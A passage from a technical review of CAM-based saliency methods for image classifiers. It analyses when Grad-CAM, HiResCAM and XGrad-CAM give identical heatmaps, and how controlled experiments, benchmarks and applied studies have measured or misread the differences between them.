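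In ResNet-50, `layer4` also halves the grid's height and width. Its first 3 × 3 convolution moves two positions at a time, so neighbouring interior positions feed one, two or four outputs. This adds a regular pattern to the irregular variation that the ReLUs cause in the gradient at `layer3`. A standard ResNet that gives one shared map at `layer4` will therefore generally give several different maps at `layer3`. The grad-cam package averages the maps when the user passes several target layers, so passing both layers is enough to separate the methods.

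### Which methods coincide on which network

The table covers CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM. Its last column lists which of them give the same heatmap as each other for every image under the same post-processing. CAM's formula also works with max or log-sum-exp pooling followed by a linear layer, though the map no longer divides the score among positions.

| Architecture | Target layer | Methods that coincide |
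|---|---|---|
| GAP, then one linear layer (standard ResNet) | `layer4`, after the last ReLU | CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM |
| GAP, then several layers | Layer that feeds the pooling | Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM |
| DenseNet in MONAI | `class_layers.relu`, after the last ReLU | CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM |
| DenseNet in PyTorch | `features[-1]`, before the last ReLU | None |
| Standard ResNet | A convolution inside the last block, or `layer3` | None |
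| Max or log-sum-exp pooling, then one linear layer | Layer that feeds the pooling | CAM and Grad-CAM |
| Generalised-mean pooling with $p \neq 1$, then one linear layer | Layer that feeds the pooling | None |
| Flattened feature maps, then one linear layer | Last convolutional layer | None |
| VGG-16 | Last convolutional layer or `features[-1]` | None |

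## Controlled experiments on the final layers

The algebra shows which methods must coincide, but not how much the others differ on a trained network. Two studies measured these differences on networks with known final layers. Draelos and Carin removed GAP from two networks and compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the modified networks. Bin Zaqy and Bent compared the same two methods on three networks with GAP and one without. Each comparison applied both methods to the same trained network and the same images, so any difference between their heatmaps comes from the methods.

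### Two networks rebuilt without average pooling

Draelos and Carin kept the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced everything after them with two new layers. The first is a convolution with 512 filters of size 2 × 2 and no padding, which would turn a 7 × 7 grid into a 6 × 6 one. Its output goes directly into a fully connected layer with a separate weight for every position of every feature map, or 18,432 weights per class on a 6 × 6 grid. Both new layers started from random values and were trained together with the old ones. The new convolution served as the target layer.

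The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset in which annotators have outlined objects of 20 classes. The training set held 7,087 photographs, including extra images from a related dataset. Training used only the list of classes in each photograph, not the outlines. The comparison used 1,449 validation photographs with 2,148 class outlines.

Draelos and Carin measured each heatmap's correctness by its L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from "the locations the model used". For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the rebuilt ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes on the rebuilt DenseNet. For HiResCAM, the mean distance was 0 in every class on both networks.

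Those zeros follow from the definition of the ground truth. Draelos and Carin define the locations the network uses by the products of weight and activation that the final layer adds up. On these networks those products are the HiResCAM map, so any other images would have given the same zeros. The Grad-CAM figures are therefore distances between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and they show that the two methods differ on these networks. They have no natural unit, because they depend on the size of the grid and the scaling of the maps. They also cannot show which method is right; that claim rests on the proof for this type of head. HiResCAM's score of zero on the masked VGG in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* is more independent evidence, because the unused strip was defined without HiResCAM's formula.

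### Overlap with the object

Draelos and Carin also compared the heatmaps with the outlines using intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the object divided by the total area they cover. Defining a region from a heatmap requires a cut-off, so they tried 49 and kept the best one for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher overall, with 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet and 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet.

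They don't count this against HiResCAM, because they reject IoU as a test of whether an explanation is correct. IoU is a valid test only if the network recognises an object by looking at the object itself. A network may recognise trains by the tracks and boats by the water. A truthful heatmap would then highlight the tracks and score badly, while a misleading one that covered the train would score well. People use explanations partly to discover such shortcuts, and IoU penalises a method for revealing them.

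Draelos and Carin accept IoU as a measure of the network as long as the explanation method is faithful. They conclude from HiResCAM's low IoU values that both networks seem to rely partly on background and on objects that occur together. But the values could also be low because classifiers tend to focus on small distinctive parts of an object, as Draelos and Carin point out. For example, a heatmap confined to a dog's head has a low IoU with the whole dog.

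IoU is also a poor measure of whether two methods give the same map. The table lists six of the 20 classes on the rebuilt ResNet.

| Class | L2 distance between the methods | Grad-CAM IoU (%) | HiResCAM IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3.03 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Dog | 2.57 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Train | 1.56 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Person | 1.08 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Car | 1.05 | 34.1 | 27.8 |
| Sofa | 0.63 | 36.3 | 28.3 |

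On this network, the maps for airplanes have the largest L2 distance of any class but the same IoU, while the maps for sofas have the smallest distance and the largest IoU gap. Of the 20 classes, the five with the largest distances have IoU gaps of 1.5 points or less, and the gap exceeds 4 points only where the distance is below 1.1. One likely reason is that using a separate cut-off for each method cancels many differences in brightness, which the L2 distance counts in full.

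### What people saw

Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM spreads heat over a larger area than the network used. To test whether people perceive this, they hired 42 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 250 randomly chosen image-class pairs, they showed the two heatmaps from the ResNet side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. The workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object, or answered that the two were alike. Five workers answered each question for each pair, for a total of 3,750 judgements.

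People chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as "bigger" in 16 of the 20 classes, as "smoother" in all 20, and as "more focused" in 18. The margins varied a lot. For dogs, 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger, but for potted plants HiResCAM led by 68% to 22%. At most about 29% of answers in any class called the two highlights the same size, so people who knew nothing about the methods could usually see a difference. The question about focus has the same weakness as IoU, because answering it means estimating the highlight's overlap with the object.

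Draelos and Carin examined the individual channels for one image to see where the extra area came from. Of the 12 channels, out of 512, that contributed most to each heatmap, ten were the same for both methods, so the heatmaps drew largely on the same feature maps. By averaging the gradient over positions, Grad-CAM had given more emphasis to some feature maps that happened to cover more of the object.

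On medical images, a larger highlight can be misleading. In two examples from AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for findings in the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. These are selected cases, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

The natural-image experiment has no version of either network with GAP. This omission is reasonable because the distance would have been zero, but the rebuilt networks differ from the standard ones in more than the pooling. They also have an extra convolution, apparently with no ReLU after it. In the image that Draelos and Carin worked through, one of the channels that contributed most to the Grad-CAM map had a negative weight, which is possible only if its activations were mostly negative. The distances therefore don't measure how far apart the methods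 would be if only the pooling changed.

### Predicting the time of day

Bin Zaqy and Bent did include networks with GAP. They trained four networks to predict the time of day from a photograph of a plant with the background masked to black. Of the 3,765 photographs, 2,621 were used for training. On 377 test images, the networks' average errors ranged from 1.30 to 1.48 hours, compared with 2.32 hours for always guessing the mean time. Bin Zaqy and Bent compared heatmaps on the remaining 767 images, a validation set they had also used to select one checkpoint (saved version) of each network.

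ResNet18, ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2-S all have GAP in front of the head. The fourth network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one for the whole image, called the class token. The head uses only the class token. A patch can affect that token only through attention, which mixes information between patches with weights that depend on their content, so the gradient varies from patch to patch. Bin Zaqy and Bent took their heatmaps from the normalisation step at the start of the last block, just before the final round of attention.

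Their metric is a deletion test. They ranked the pixels by the absolute value of the heatmap, blackened the top 10%, and measured how far the predicted time moved, taking the shorter way around the clock, so 23:50 and 00:10 are 20 minutes apart. They repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and averaged the nine shifts. A higher score is better because it means the prediction depends on the pixels ranked highest. For classifiers, a lower deletion score is usually better, as in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026).

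The gradient methods also need a target, a single number to differentiate. The baseline target is the sum of the network's sine and cosine outputs. This sum can miss changes in the predicted time. If midnight corresponds to an angle of zero, the sine and cosine are equal at 3:00, and a slightly later prediction raises the sine by as much as it lowers the cosine. The alternative is the tangent-projected target, which combines the two gradients to keep only changes in the angle. The table gives the scores in hours.

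| Method and target | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, sum | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| HiResCAM, sum | 2.11 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| LayerCAM, sum | 5.06 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM, tangent | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 0.73 |
| HiResCAM, tangent | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |

With the sum as the target, the scores of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ by 0.002, 0.000 and 0.000 hours on the three networks with GAP, and by 0.359 hours on the transformer. With the tangent-projected target, they differ by 0.000 hours on all three networks with GAP and by 0.725 hours on the transformer.

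The equal scores are unlikely to result from a metric that is insensitive to differences between heatmaps. GAP does not guarantee that LayerCAM's heatmaps match Grad-CAM's, and LayerCAM's score differed from Grad-CAM's by 2.88 to 3.51 hours on the same three networks and images.

LayerCAM's much higher scores do not prove that it gives better explanations. About 90% of the pixels in the masked photographs are already black, so blackening them again changes nothing, and a heatmap that ranks this empty background above the plant gets a low score for that reason alone. The score also depends on the choice of target. When Bin Zaqy and Bent tried different targets on 100 images with ResNet18, Grad-CAM's score ranged from 1.64 to 2.95 hours, a wider range than any gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in the table.

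### The transformer results

On the transformer, Grad-CAM scores higher with the sum, and HiResCAM scores higher with the tangent-projected target. Bin Zaqy and Bent conclude that on networks without GAP the choice between CAM methods matters about twice as much for the tangent-projected target. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one checkpoint of one transformer. In a separate experiment on gaze direction, they trained a ResNet18 five times and found that, at 10% deletion, retraining caused about six times as much uncertainty as the choice of images. The 767 plant images therefore cannot make up for the lack of repeated training runs. Retraining could change the 0.359 and 0.725 considerably, but it would not separate the methods on the networks with GAP, where the architecture forces them to agree.

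All the CAM methods also did poorly on the transformer. Occlusion, a slower method that covers one small area of the image at a time and records the change in the prediction, scored 8.11 hours there, compared with at most 1.46 hours for the methods in the table. Bin Zaqy and Bent caution that the low scores are specific to the layer they chose.

Some scores in the transformer column are also close by accident. With the sum as the target, HiResCAM scores 0.74 and LayerCAM 0.75, and Grad-CAM scores 0.73 with the tangent-projected target. Nothing in the architecture makes these three maps equal. A reader who saw such close scores on a ResNet could easily have concluded that the maps were identical by construction.

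### The remaining 0.002 hours and the insertion test

According to the proof, the scores on ResNet18 should be identical, but with the sum as the target they differ by 0.002 hours, or about seven seconds. Rounding is the likely cause, judging by a similar case that Bin Zaqy and Bent traced in detail. They compared the tangent-projected target with the predicted angle. For any one image, the two heatmaps differ only by a positive factor, so they should rank the pixels identically, yet the scores differed by 0.012 hours.

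The scores differed because of tied pixels, and only when the test deleted 80% or 90% of the image. The final ReLU had set between 6% and 50% of the pixels to exactly zero. Once the test had deleted all the other pixels, it had to choose among the zeros, and the program could break these ties differently for the two heatmaps. At smaller fractions, rounding also swapped a few nearly tied pixels, but this did not change the reported scores.

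Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do their arithmetic in different orders, so their maps can differ in the last decimal places and have the same problem. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation for the 0.002 hours, but comparing the raw maps would settle it. If ties are responsible, the maps should agree up to rounding, and the gap in the scores should appear mainly at the largest deletion fractions.

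Bin Zaqy and Bent also ran an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of heat instead of deleting them. On 50 images with ResNet18, six CAM variants all scored between 1.795 and 1.870 hours. Switching a method from the sum to the tangent-projected target changed its score by less than 0.001 hours, but the same switch moved Grad-CAM from 2.10 to 1.58 in the deletion test. The heatmaps do differ, but the insertion test could not distinguish them, so someone who ran only this test might have concluded that all six variants give the same explanation. Bin Zaqy and Bent draw no conclusions from the insertion test.

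### The missing pooling experiment

Neither study changes only the pooling layer. Draelos and Carin include no network with GAP, and the network without GAP in the plant study is a transformer, which differs from a ResNet in almost every layer. The proofs support the claim that the methods coincide without such an experiment. They cannot establish how much the methods differ under another kind of pooling, because that depends on the feature maps and weights that training produces.

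Another network in Bin Zaqy and Bent's paper comes closer to a controlled experiment. It is a small convolutional network that averages each feature map over blocks, leaving a 4 × 4 grid instead of a single number, then applies a linear layer. Its inputs are artificial images whose left half encodes a direction and whose right half encodes only a magnitude. With the tangent-projected target, when the direction was an angle in the plane, Grad-CAM put 80% of its heat on the left half and HiResCAM put 67% there. For directions in three dimensions, the figures were 99% and 72%. The methods clearly differ here, as the theory allows when the average pooling is not global. But Bin Zaqy and Bent took the heatmaps from a convolution followed by a ReLU, which may account for part of the gap. They also did not train a matching network with GAP for comparison.

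The missing experiment would train one architecture, such as ResNet-50, several times with the same data, pretrained weights and schedule, varying only the pooling. Log-sum-exp pooling suits this well because changing its parameter $r$ moves it from average to max pooling without adding weights. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, tested this kind of pooling in various computer vision networks. They use a temperature, which corresponds to $1/r$ and is learned during training in some of their networks. Fixing $r$ in advance would be better for comparing CAM methods, because every run at a given setting would then use the same pooling.

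Researchers have compared pooling layers before, but for other purposes. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of classifying tiny objects in large images, tests maximum, mean, log-sum-exp and attention pooling. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), also by Draelos and Carin, reports that AxialNet performs better with average than with max pooling. Such comparisons already require training the networks, which is the most demanding part of the missing experiment. The remaining step is to compute several heatmaps on each trained network.

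The heatmaps should come from the layer that feeds the pooling, after the last ReLU, and the comparison should use the maps themselves as well as their scores. With GAP, the distance between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should be zero up to rounding in every run. LayerCAM should still differ from both, which would confirm that the measure can detect a difference. As $r$ increases, the distance between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should grow, but nobody knows how fast. Each setting needs several training runs to distinguish the effect of the pooling from ordinary variation between runs.

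One could make a second set of networks by replacing the pooling in the GAP-trained networks without retraining them. Grad-CAM's map of the raw class score would stay the same for every $r$, so any gap between the methods would come from the change in HiResCAM's map alone. Comparing this gap with the one in the retrained networks would show how much training with a different pooling layer enlarges or shrinks it.

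A less demanding version could start from Draelos and Carin's rebuilt networks. Inserting GAP between the new convolution and the fully connected layer, then retraining, would supply the comparison their study lacks. This would not isolate the effect of pooling perfectly, because the final layer would also shrink to 512 weights per class, but both versions would use the same data and the same design for all the convolutional layers.

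## What benchmarks across many architectures show

The proofs show which methods must coincide on a given network. Benchmarks can measure how much the other methods differ on networks people use. Some benchmarks compare methods on one network, while others check whether a map changes with the class or compare one method's maps across networks.

### Twelve networks and two target layers

Cai compared gradient-based methods on the same eight convolutional networks and four sizes of Swin Transformer, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and ends in global average pooling. Each method explained the network's top prediction for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

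Cai used six metrics. Average drop is the relative fall in the network's confidence when the image is multiplied by its heatmap. Average drop in deletion is the fall when the image is multiplied by one minus the heatmap, so higher is better. Increase in confidence is the share of images for which multiplying by the heatmap raises confidence. Complexity is the total heat in the map, and coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map made from the image multiplied by the heatmap. The sixth metric, ADCC, combines coherency, complexity and average drop into one score out of 100.

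Cai ran the benchmark at two target layers. At the layer that feeds the pooling, Cai left out HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM because earlier papers had proved them equal to Grad-CAM there. This saved computing time, but it means the benchmark doesn't test that equality. At the last convolution, where the proof doesn't apply, Cai ran all three methods separately. The table gives the average drop in per cent, where lower is better.

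| Network | Shared map, layer before pooling | Grad-CAM, last convolution | HiResCAM, last convolution | XGrad-CAM, last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.73 | 20.03 | 21.47 | 48.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.84 | 16.91 | 18.00 | 40.03 |
| ResNet-101 | 12.83 | 14.59 | 15.45 | 35.35 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.44 | 14.11 | 15.02 | 33.37 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 12.19 | 13.69 | 14.60 | 31.89 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 18.27 | 16.97 | 15.90 | 55.12 |

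The methods give different results at the last convolution, as the algebra allows. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ by only 0.9 to 1.4 points, while XGrad-CAM is at least 18 points worse than Grad-CAM on every network. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's activations, and before the last ReLU that sum can be close to zero or negative. Testing only at this layer would make XGrad-CAM look much worse than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, although the two methods are identical one layer later.

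LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise must also give the same map on VGG-16, even at the last convolution, before the ReLU. The ReLU directly follows that convolution and passes no gradient where the activation is negative, so both maps are zero at the only positions where the methods could differ. Their benchmark scores there agree to two decimals on all six metrics, with an average drop of 57.16% for both. On ResNet-50, where batch normalisation and a skip connection come before the ReLU, their average drops differ, at 19.18% and 18.51%.

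On MobileNet-V2, the same two methods also agree to two decimals on all six metrics, although the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Batch normalisation comes between the convolution and the ReLU, and it could let a negative activation through by adding a positive shift. Training may have produced shifts that rarely do this. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish this case from the structural identity on VGG-16.

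### Two mismatches in the tables

VGG-16 has no global average pooling (GAP), so Cai reports results for all three methods at both layers. At the later layer, the average drop was 22.67% for Grad-CAM, 25.07% for HiResCAM and 20.42% for XGrad-CAM. The methods give different results, as expected, but the HiResCAM figure doesn't fit Cai's description of the layer.

Cai describes the later layer as the ReLU. HiResCAM gives the same map before and after a ReLU, so its scores should match at that layer and at the last convolution, but the average drop is 25.07% at one and 73.26% at the other. Cai probably used the output of the max-pooling layer, which comes between the ReLU and the adaptive average pooling in PyTorch's VGG-16.

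The complexity scores support this explanation. HiResCAM's complexity is 27.90 at the later layer and 12.34 at the last convolution. Before max pooling, each channel contributes at only one of the four positions in a block, so the finer map has more gaps with low values. Multiplying an image by this map hides more of the image and lowers the network's confidence further. If this is right, the large change in HiResCAM's scores comes from the max pooling, not the ReLU.

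The other mismatch is in Cai's comparison of which score to differentiate, which lists Grad-CAM's results on ResNet-18 for the raw score, the probability and the combination of the two. The row for the combination gives an average drop of 18.71%, but the main results give 18.73% for the same method, network, layer and score. All six values in the row match ShapleyCAM's main results exactly, so Cai probably copied the wrong row. The error is too small to change the conclusion, since the average drop was above 30% for both alternatives. But the row would mislead a reader checking whether Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM coincide, because it makes their results look identical.

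### Close scores on different maps

Even without such errors, maps can differ more than a small gap in their scores suggests. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM differ by up to 4.65 points in average drop, but their ADCC scores are 78.14, 78.39 and 78.81. HiResCAM has the worst average drop of the three but also the lowest complexity, which ADCC rewards, so the two differences largely cancel.

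ResNet-50 has a similar case at the layer before the pooling. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM Elementwise have almost equal average drops, but their complexity scores differ slightly, at 41.16 and 41.74. The two methods therefore agree only approximately, as expected from the damping in Grad-CAM++.

On ResNet-50, a baseline with random channel weights has an ADCC of 48.77, while all the real methods score between 76.87 and 78.77. At least on this metric, using the network's own gradients matters far more here than which formula is used.

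Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM also coincide on Swin, a transformer that averages its final features over positions. This shows that their equivalence depends on the pooling rather than on convolutions. Cai then moved the target to the first normalisation layer of the last transformer block, which comes before a round of attention. On the smallest Swin, this raised Grad-CAM's average drop from 31.89% to 85.97%, while HiResCAM scored 89.56% and XGrad-CAM 76.20%. All three did worse than random weights, which scored 70.38%. Cai suggests that simple derivative-based approximations may not capture attention well.

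### Equal scores near a ceiling

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks with 1,000 images. Only one of the networks, ResNet-50, is purely convolutional, and only two of the methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, are CAM methods. These two can give different maps even on networks with global average pooling, so the benchmark cannot test whether Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give identical maps on those networks. It does show that a metric can easily make two different methods look the same.

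One of the localisation metrics was the pointing game, scored here against a box around the object. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.98 and Grad-CAM++ 0.97. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, they scored 0.93 and 0.49. The methods differ on both networks, even though their scores are close on ResNet-50.

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so picking points at random would score about 0.6. On a 7 × 7 heatmap, a box of that size contains about 29 of the 49 cells, and the score is the same whichever of them is hottest. Eight of the eleven methods that apply to ResNet-50 score at least 0.92. Nishankar and colleagues call this saturation and warn that a perfect score shows only that the peak stayed inside a large central rectangle.

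They therefore measure localisation mainly with a stricter metric, the share of the total heat that lies within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18. The table compares the two metrics on six of the networks.

| Network | Pointing game, Grad-CAM | Pointing game, Grad-CAM++ | Heat on object, Grad-CAM | Heat on object, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
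| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

On ResNet-50, the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.01 to 0.07 on the stricter metric. Grad-CAM++ maps are also more spread out, with a concentration score of 0.471 against 0.597 for Grad-CAM. Both results are expected from a method that discards negative weights. On Swin-B, the two methods remain close even on the stricter metric, but similar averages over 1,000 images don't show that the maps match on any given image.

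Some of Cai's metrics have a similar weakness. Cai cites a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, which gives nearly every pixel the same weight. Multiplying an image by this map barely changes the image, so Fake-CAM scores almost perfectly on average drop and coherency.

A metric can also fail to separate methods because it is too noisy. One metric Nishankar and colleagues used, faithfulness correlation, compares the heat assigned to random sets of pixels with the change in the output when those pixels are altered. Every method's average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. A test for differences among the methods gave p = 0.57. Even completely different heatmaps would get near-equal scores on this metric. Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to their settings, which used 20 random sets per image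 instead of the default 100.

### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure of Grad-CAM++ to the denominator of its coefficient. They argue that global attention links all positions, so the third derivatives have many terms of varying sign that can cancel the second derivative and bring the denominator close to zero. As evidence, they measured how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, the average was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B, which uses local attention, both were about 0.2.

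The networks clearly differ, but the proposed explanation is doubtful. The published formula uses squares and cubes of the gradient in place of those derivatives, so the proposed cancellation cannot occur in it. Its denominator can still come close to zero at a position with a positive gradient if the channel's activations have a negative sum, which is possible at the normalisation layer used on ViT-B/16. Nobody appears to have checked how often this happens there.

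Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images with their own code instead of the grad-cam package. Grad-CAM++ remained unstable on ViT-B/16. A few extreme values, the largest being 523, raised its average to 18.1, while its median was 2.03. Grad-CAM's average fell from 1.94 to 0.27, a factor of seven. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this drop to the library and the target layer. Since they name the same layer for both runs, the library is the likelier cause, although the set of images was also smaller. The drop is far larger than many of the differences that benchmarks use to rank methods.

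Nishankar and colleagues tested whether explainability transfers, the question in their title, by ranking the methods on each network and comparing the rankings. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These rankings don't show whether heatmaps agree across networks, because a method could rank first on two networks and highlight different parts of the same image on each. Saturation also affects the rankings, because gaps of 0.01 between scores near the ceiling can decide a method's place.

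### Whether the map changes with the class

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether a method gives different maps for the network's two most likely classes. They took the highest-valued 5% of pixels in each map and measured the share common to both sets. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. For each network, they drew 1,000 images and kept those the network classified correctly.

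They also introduced their own method, CASE, which is designed to separate similar classes. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class. It then removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as this average. If $g$ is the target's gradient and $\bar{g}$ the average, both taken over all channels and positions, the result is

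$$g - \frac{\langle g, \bar{g}\rangle}{\lVert\bar{g}\rVert^2}\,\bar{g}$$

The fraction is one number for the whole image. Just before a GAP layer, both gradients are constant across positions, so the resulting gradient is too. Averaging it over positions would therefore not change CASE's map, just as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map there.

The table shows which methods passed. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

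| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, `norm5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four methods failed on ResNet-50. The test compared each method only with itself, on two classes, so the failures don't show that the four methods' maps match each other. The p-values behind the table also don't measure how large the overlaps were.

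A method can fail the test without being at fault, because the two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may use the same part of the image for both. On a standard ResNet-50, at the layer before the pooling, Grad-CAM's raw map is an exact breakdown of the class score. If its maps for two breeds overlap there, the two scores get their largest contributions from the same places. CASE is designed to show only what favours a class over the ones it is often confused with. It subtracts what the classes share, which partly explains its low overlap.

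A method can pass the overlap test and still produce poor maps. Grad-CAM++ passed on VGG-19, where Grad-CAM failed, but in the viewer study by Fu and colleagues on VGG-16, people identified the intended class far less often from Grad-CAM++ pictures than from Grad-CAM ones. The viewer study tested whether the picture showed the right one of two objects, while the overlap test measures only whether the map moved. Williamson and colleagues also deleted the hottest 5% of pixels, and on VGG-19 this lowered the network's confidence least for Grad-CAM++, by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.133 for Grad-CAM.

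On ResNet-50, the same deletion test hardly separated the six methods. The average fall in confidence ranged from 0.134 to 0.141, and none of the other five differed significantly from CASE. The overlap test, by contrast, separated CASE and Score-CAM from the other four.

### The DenseNet comparison

All six methods passed on DenseNet-201 when the target layer was the last convolution, but only CASE and Score-CAM passed when it was `norm5`, the batch normalisation layer near the end of the network. The network and its predictions were the same in both cases, so the other four methods failed at `norm5` only because of the change in target layer. Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet-201 five times on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, and every method passed each time, so the result at the last convolution is unlikely to be an accident of training.

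They attribute this to sparse activation. At the last convolution, fewer than 20 channels per image were active on average, compared with several hundred in the other networks. At `norm5`, about 1,050 channels were typically active, which they describe as nearly all of them. They conclude that the last convolution responds with a small set of features specific to each class.

But these counts don't account for how many channels each layer has. Each layer in a DenseNet adds a few feature maps to those it receives, and in DenseNet-201 the last convolution produces only 32, while the `norm5` layer has 1,920. The 20 active channels in the last convolution are therefore 63% of its total, and the 1,050 in `norm5` are 55%, so the last convolution may not be sparse.

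The low overlap could also come from the small number of channels. The last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the pooling layer, and the other 1,888 bypass it. A heatmap made from that convolution therefore leaves out most of the evidence behind the class score, possibly including evidence that the two classes share. One could test this by computing the maps at `norm5` from the same 32 channels only. If the overlap stayed low, the choice of channels would be responsible rather than the normalisation.

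The hottest 5% of the image also covers only a few cells on such coarse grids. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so 5% of the image is about two and a half cells. If the peak moves by one or two cells, the overlap can fall below half even though the rest of the map barely changes.

### Whether different networks give the same explanation

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They compared one method's heatmaps across these networks to see whether the heatmaps could show which cues people use. If two networks predict the ratings equally well but highlight different regions, the heatmaps cannot identify those cues.

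The study used 1,367 images and six pretrained networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins. It left the pretrained layers unchanged and trained a small head with two hidden layers on top. It trained ten versions of the head for each architecture, with different random starting values and data splits. It made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and with two methods that alter parts of the image, LIME and pixel masking.

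To measure agreement within an architecture, the study compared the ten maps of each image with one another. To measure agreement between architectures, it averaged the ten maps for each architecture and correlated the averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between training runs, so that variation is unlikely to explain low agreement between architectures.

Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the highest correlation possible given how inconsistent human ratings are. The VGG networks did so mainly by tracking image quality, which makes their heatmaps less relevant to authenticity. The other networks that predicted well usually produced stable heatmaps within an architecture, especially EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Heatmaps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well.

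The stability within an architecture is partly expected because the pretrained layers never changed. All ten versions had the same feature maps for a given image, and only the weights on those maps could differ. Retraining whole networks would be a harder test. The weak agreement between architectures shows that networks can predict well and still produce different heatmaps. It doesn't isolate the cause, since the networks differ in their layers and, for Barlow Twins, in how they were pretrained.

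These results are consistent with the identity between methods. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map at the layer before the pooling if ResNet152 passes its features to the new head through GAP, but DenseNet161 may still give a quite different map. To find out whether the highlighted cues are specific to one network, a researcher has to try another network, because using more of these methods on the same network only reproduces the same map.

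## How applied studies have read agreement between methods

Applied studies often run several CAM methods on one trained network and compare or average the heatmaps. If the target layer feeds directly into GAP, the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM must match regardless of what the network has learned, so their agreement is not evidence that the heatmap is right. To interpret a reported match, a reader needs to know the backbone (the pretrained convolutional part of the network), the head and the target layer.

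### Malware images on MobileNetV2

In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) trained networks to recognise 17 malware families from images. They converted the first 50,176 bytes of each program into an image in eight ways and trained a separate network for each. Every network has a MobileNetV2 backbone, followed by global average pooling, a 256-unit layer with a ReLU, and an output layer. The heatmaps come from the backbone's last convolutional output, which is the input to the pooling layer.

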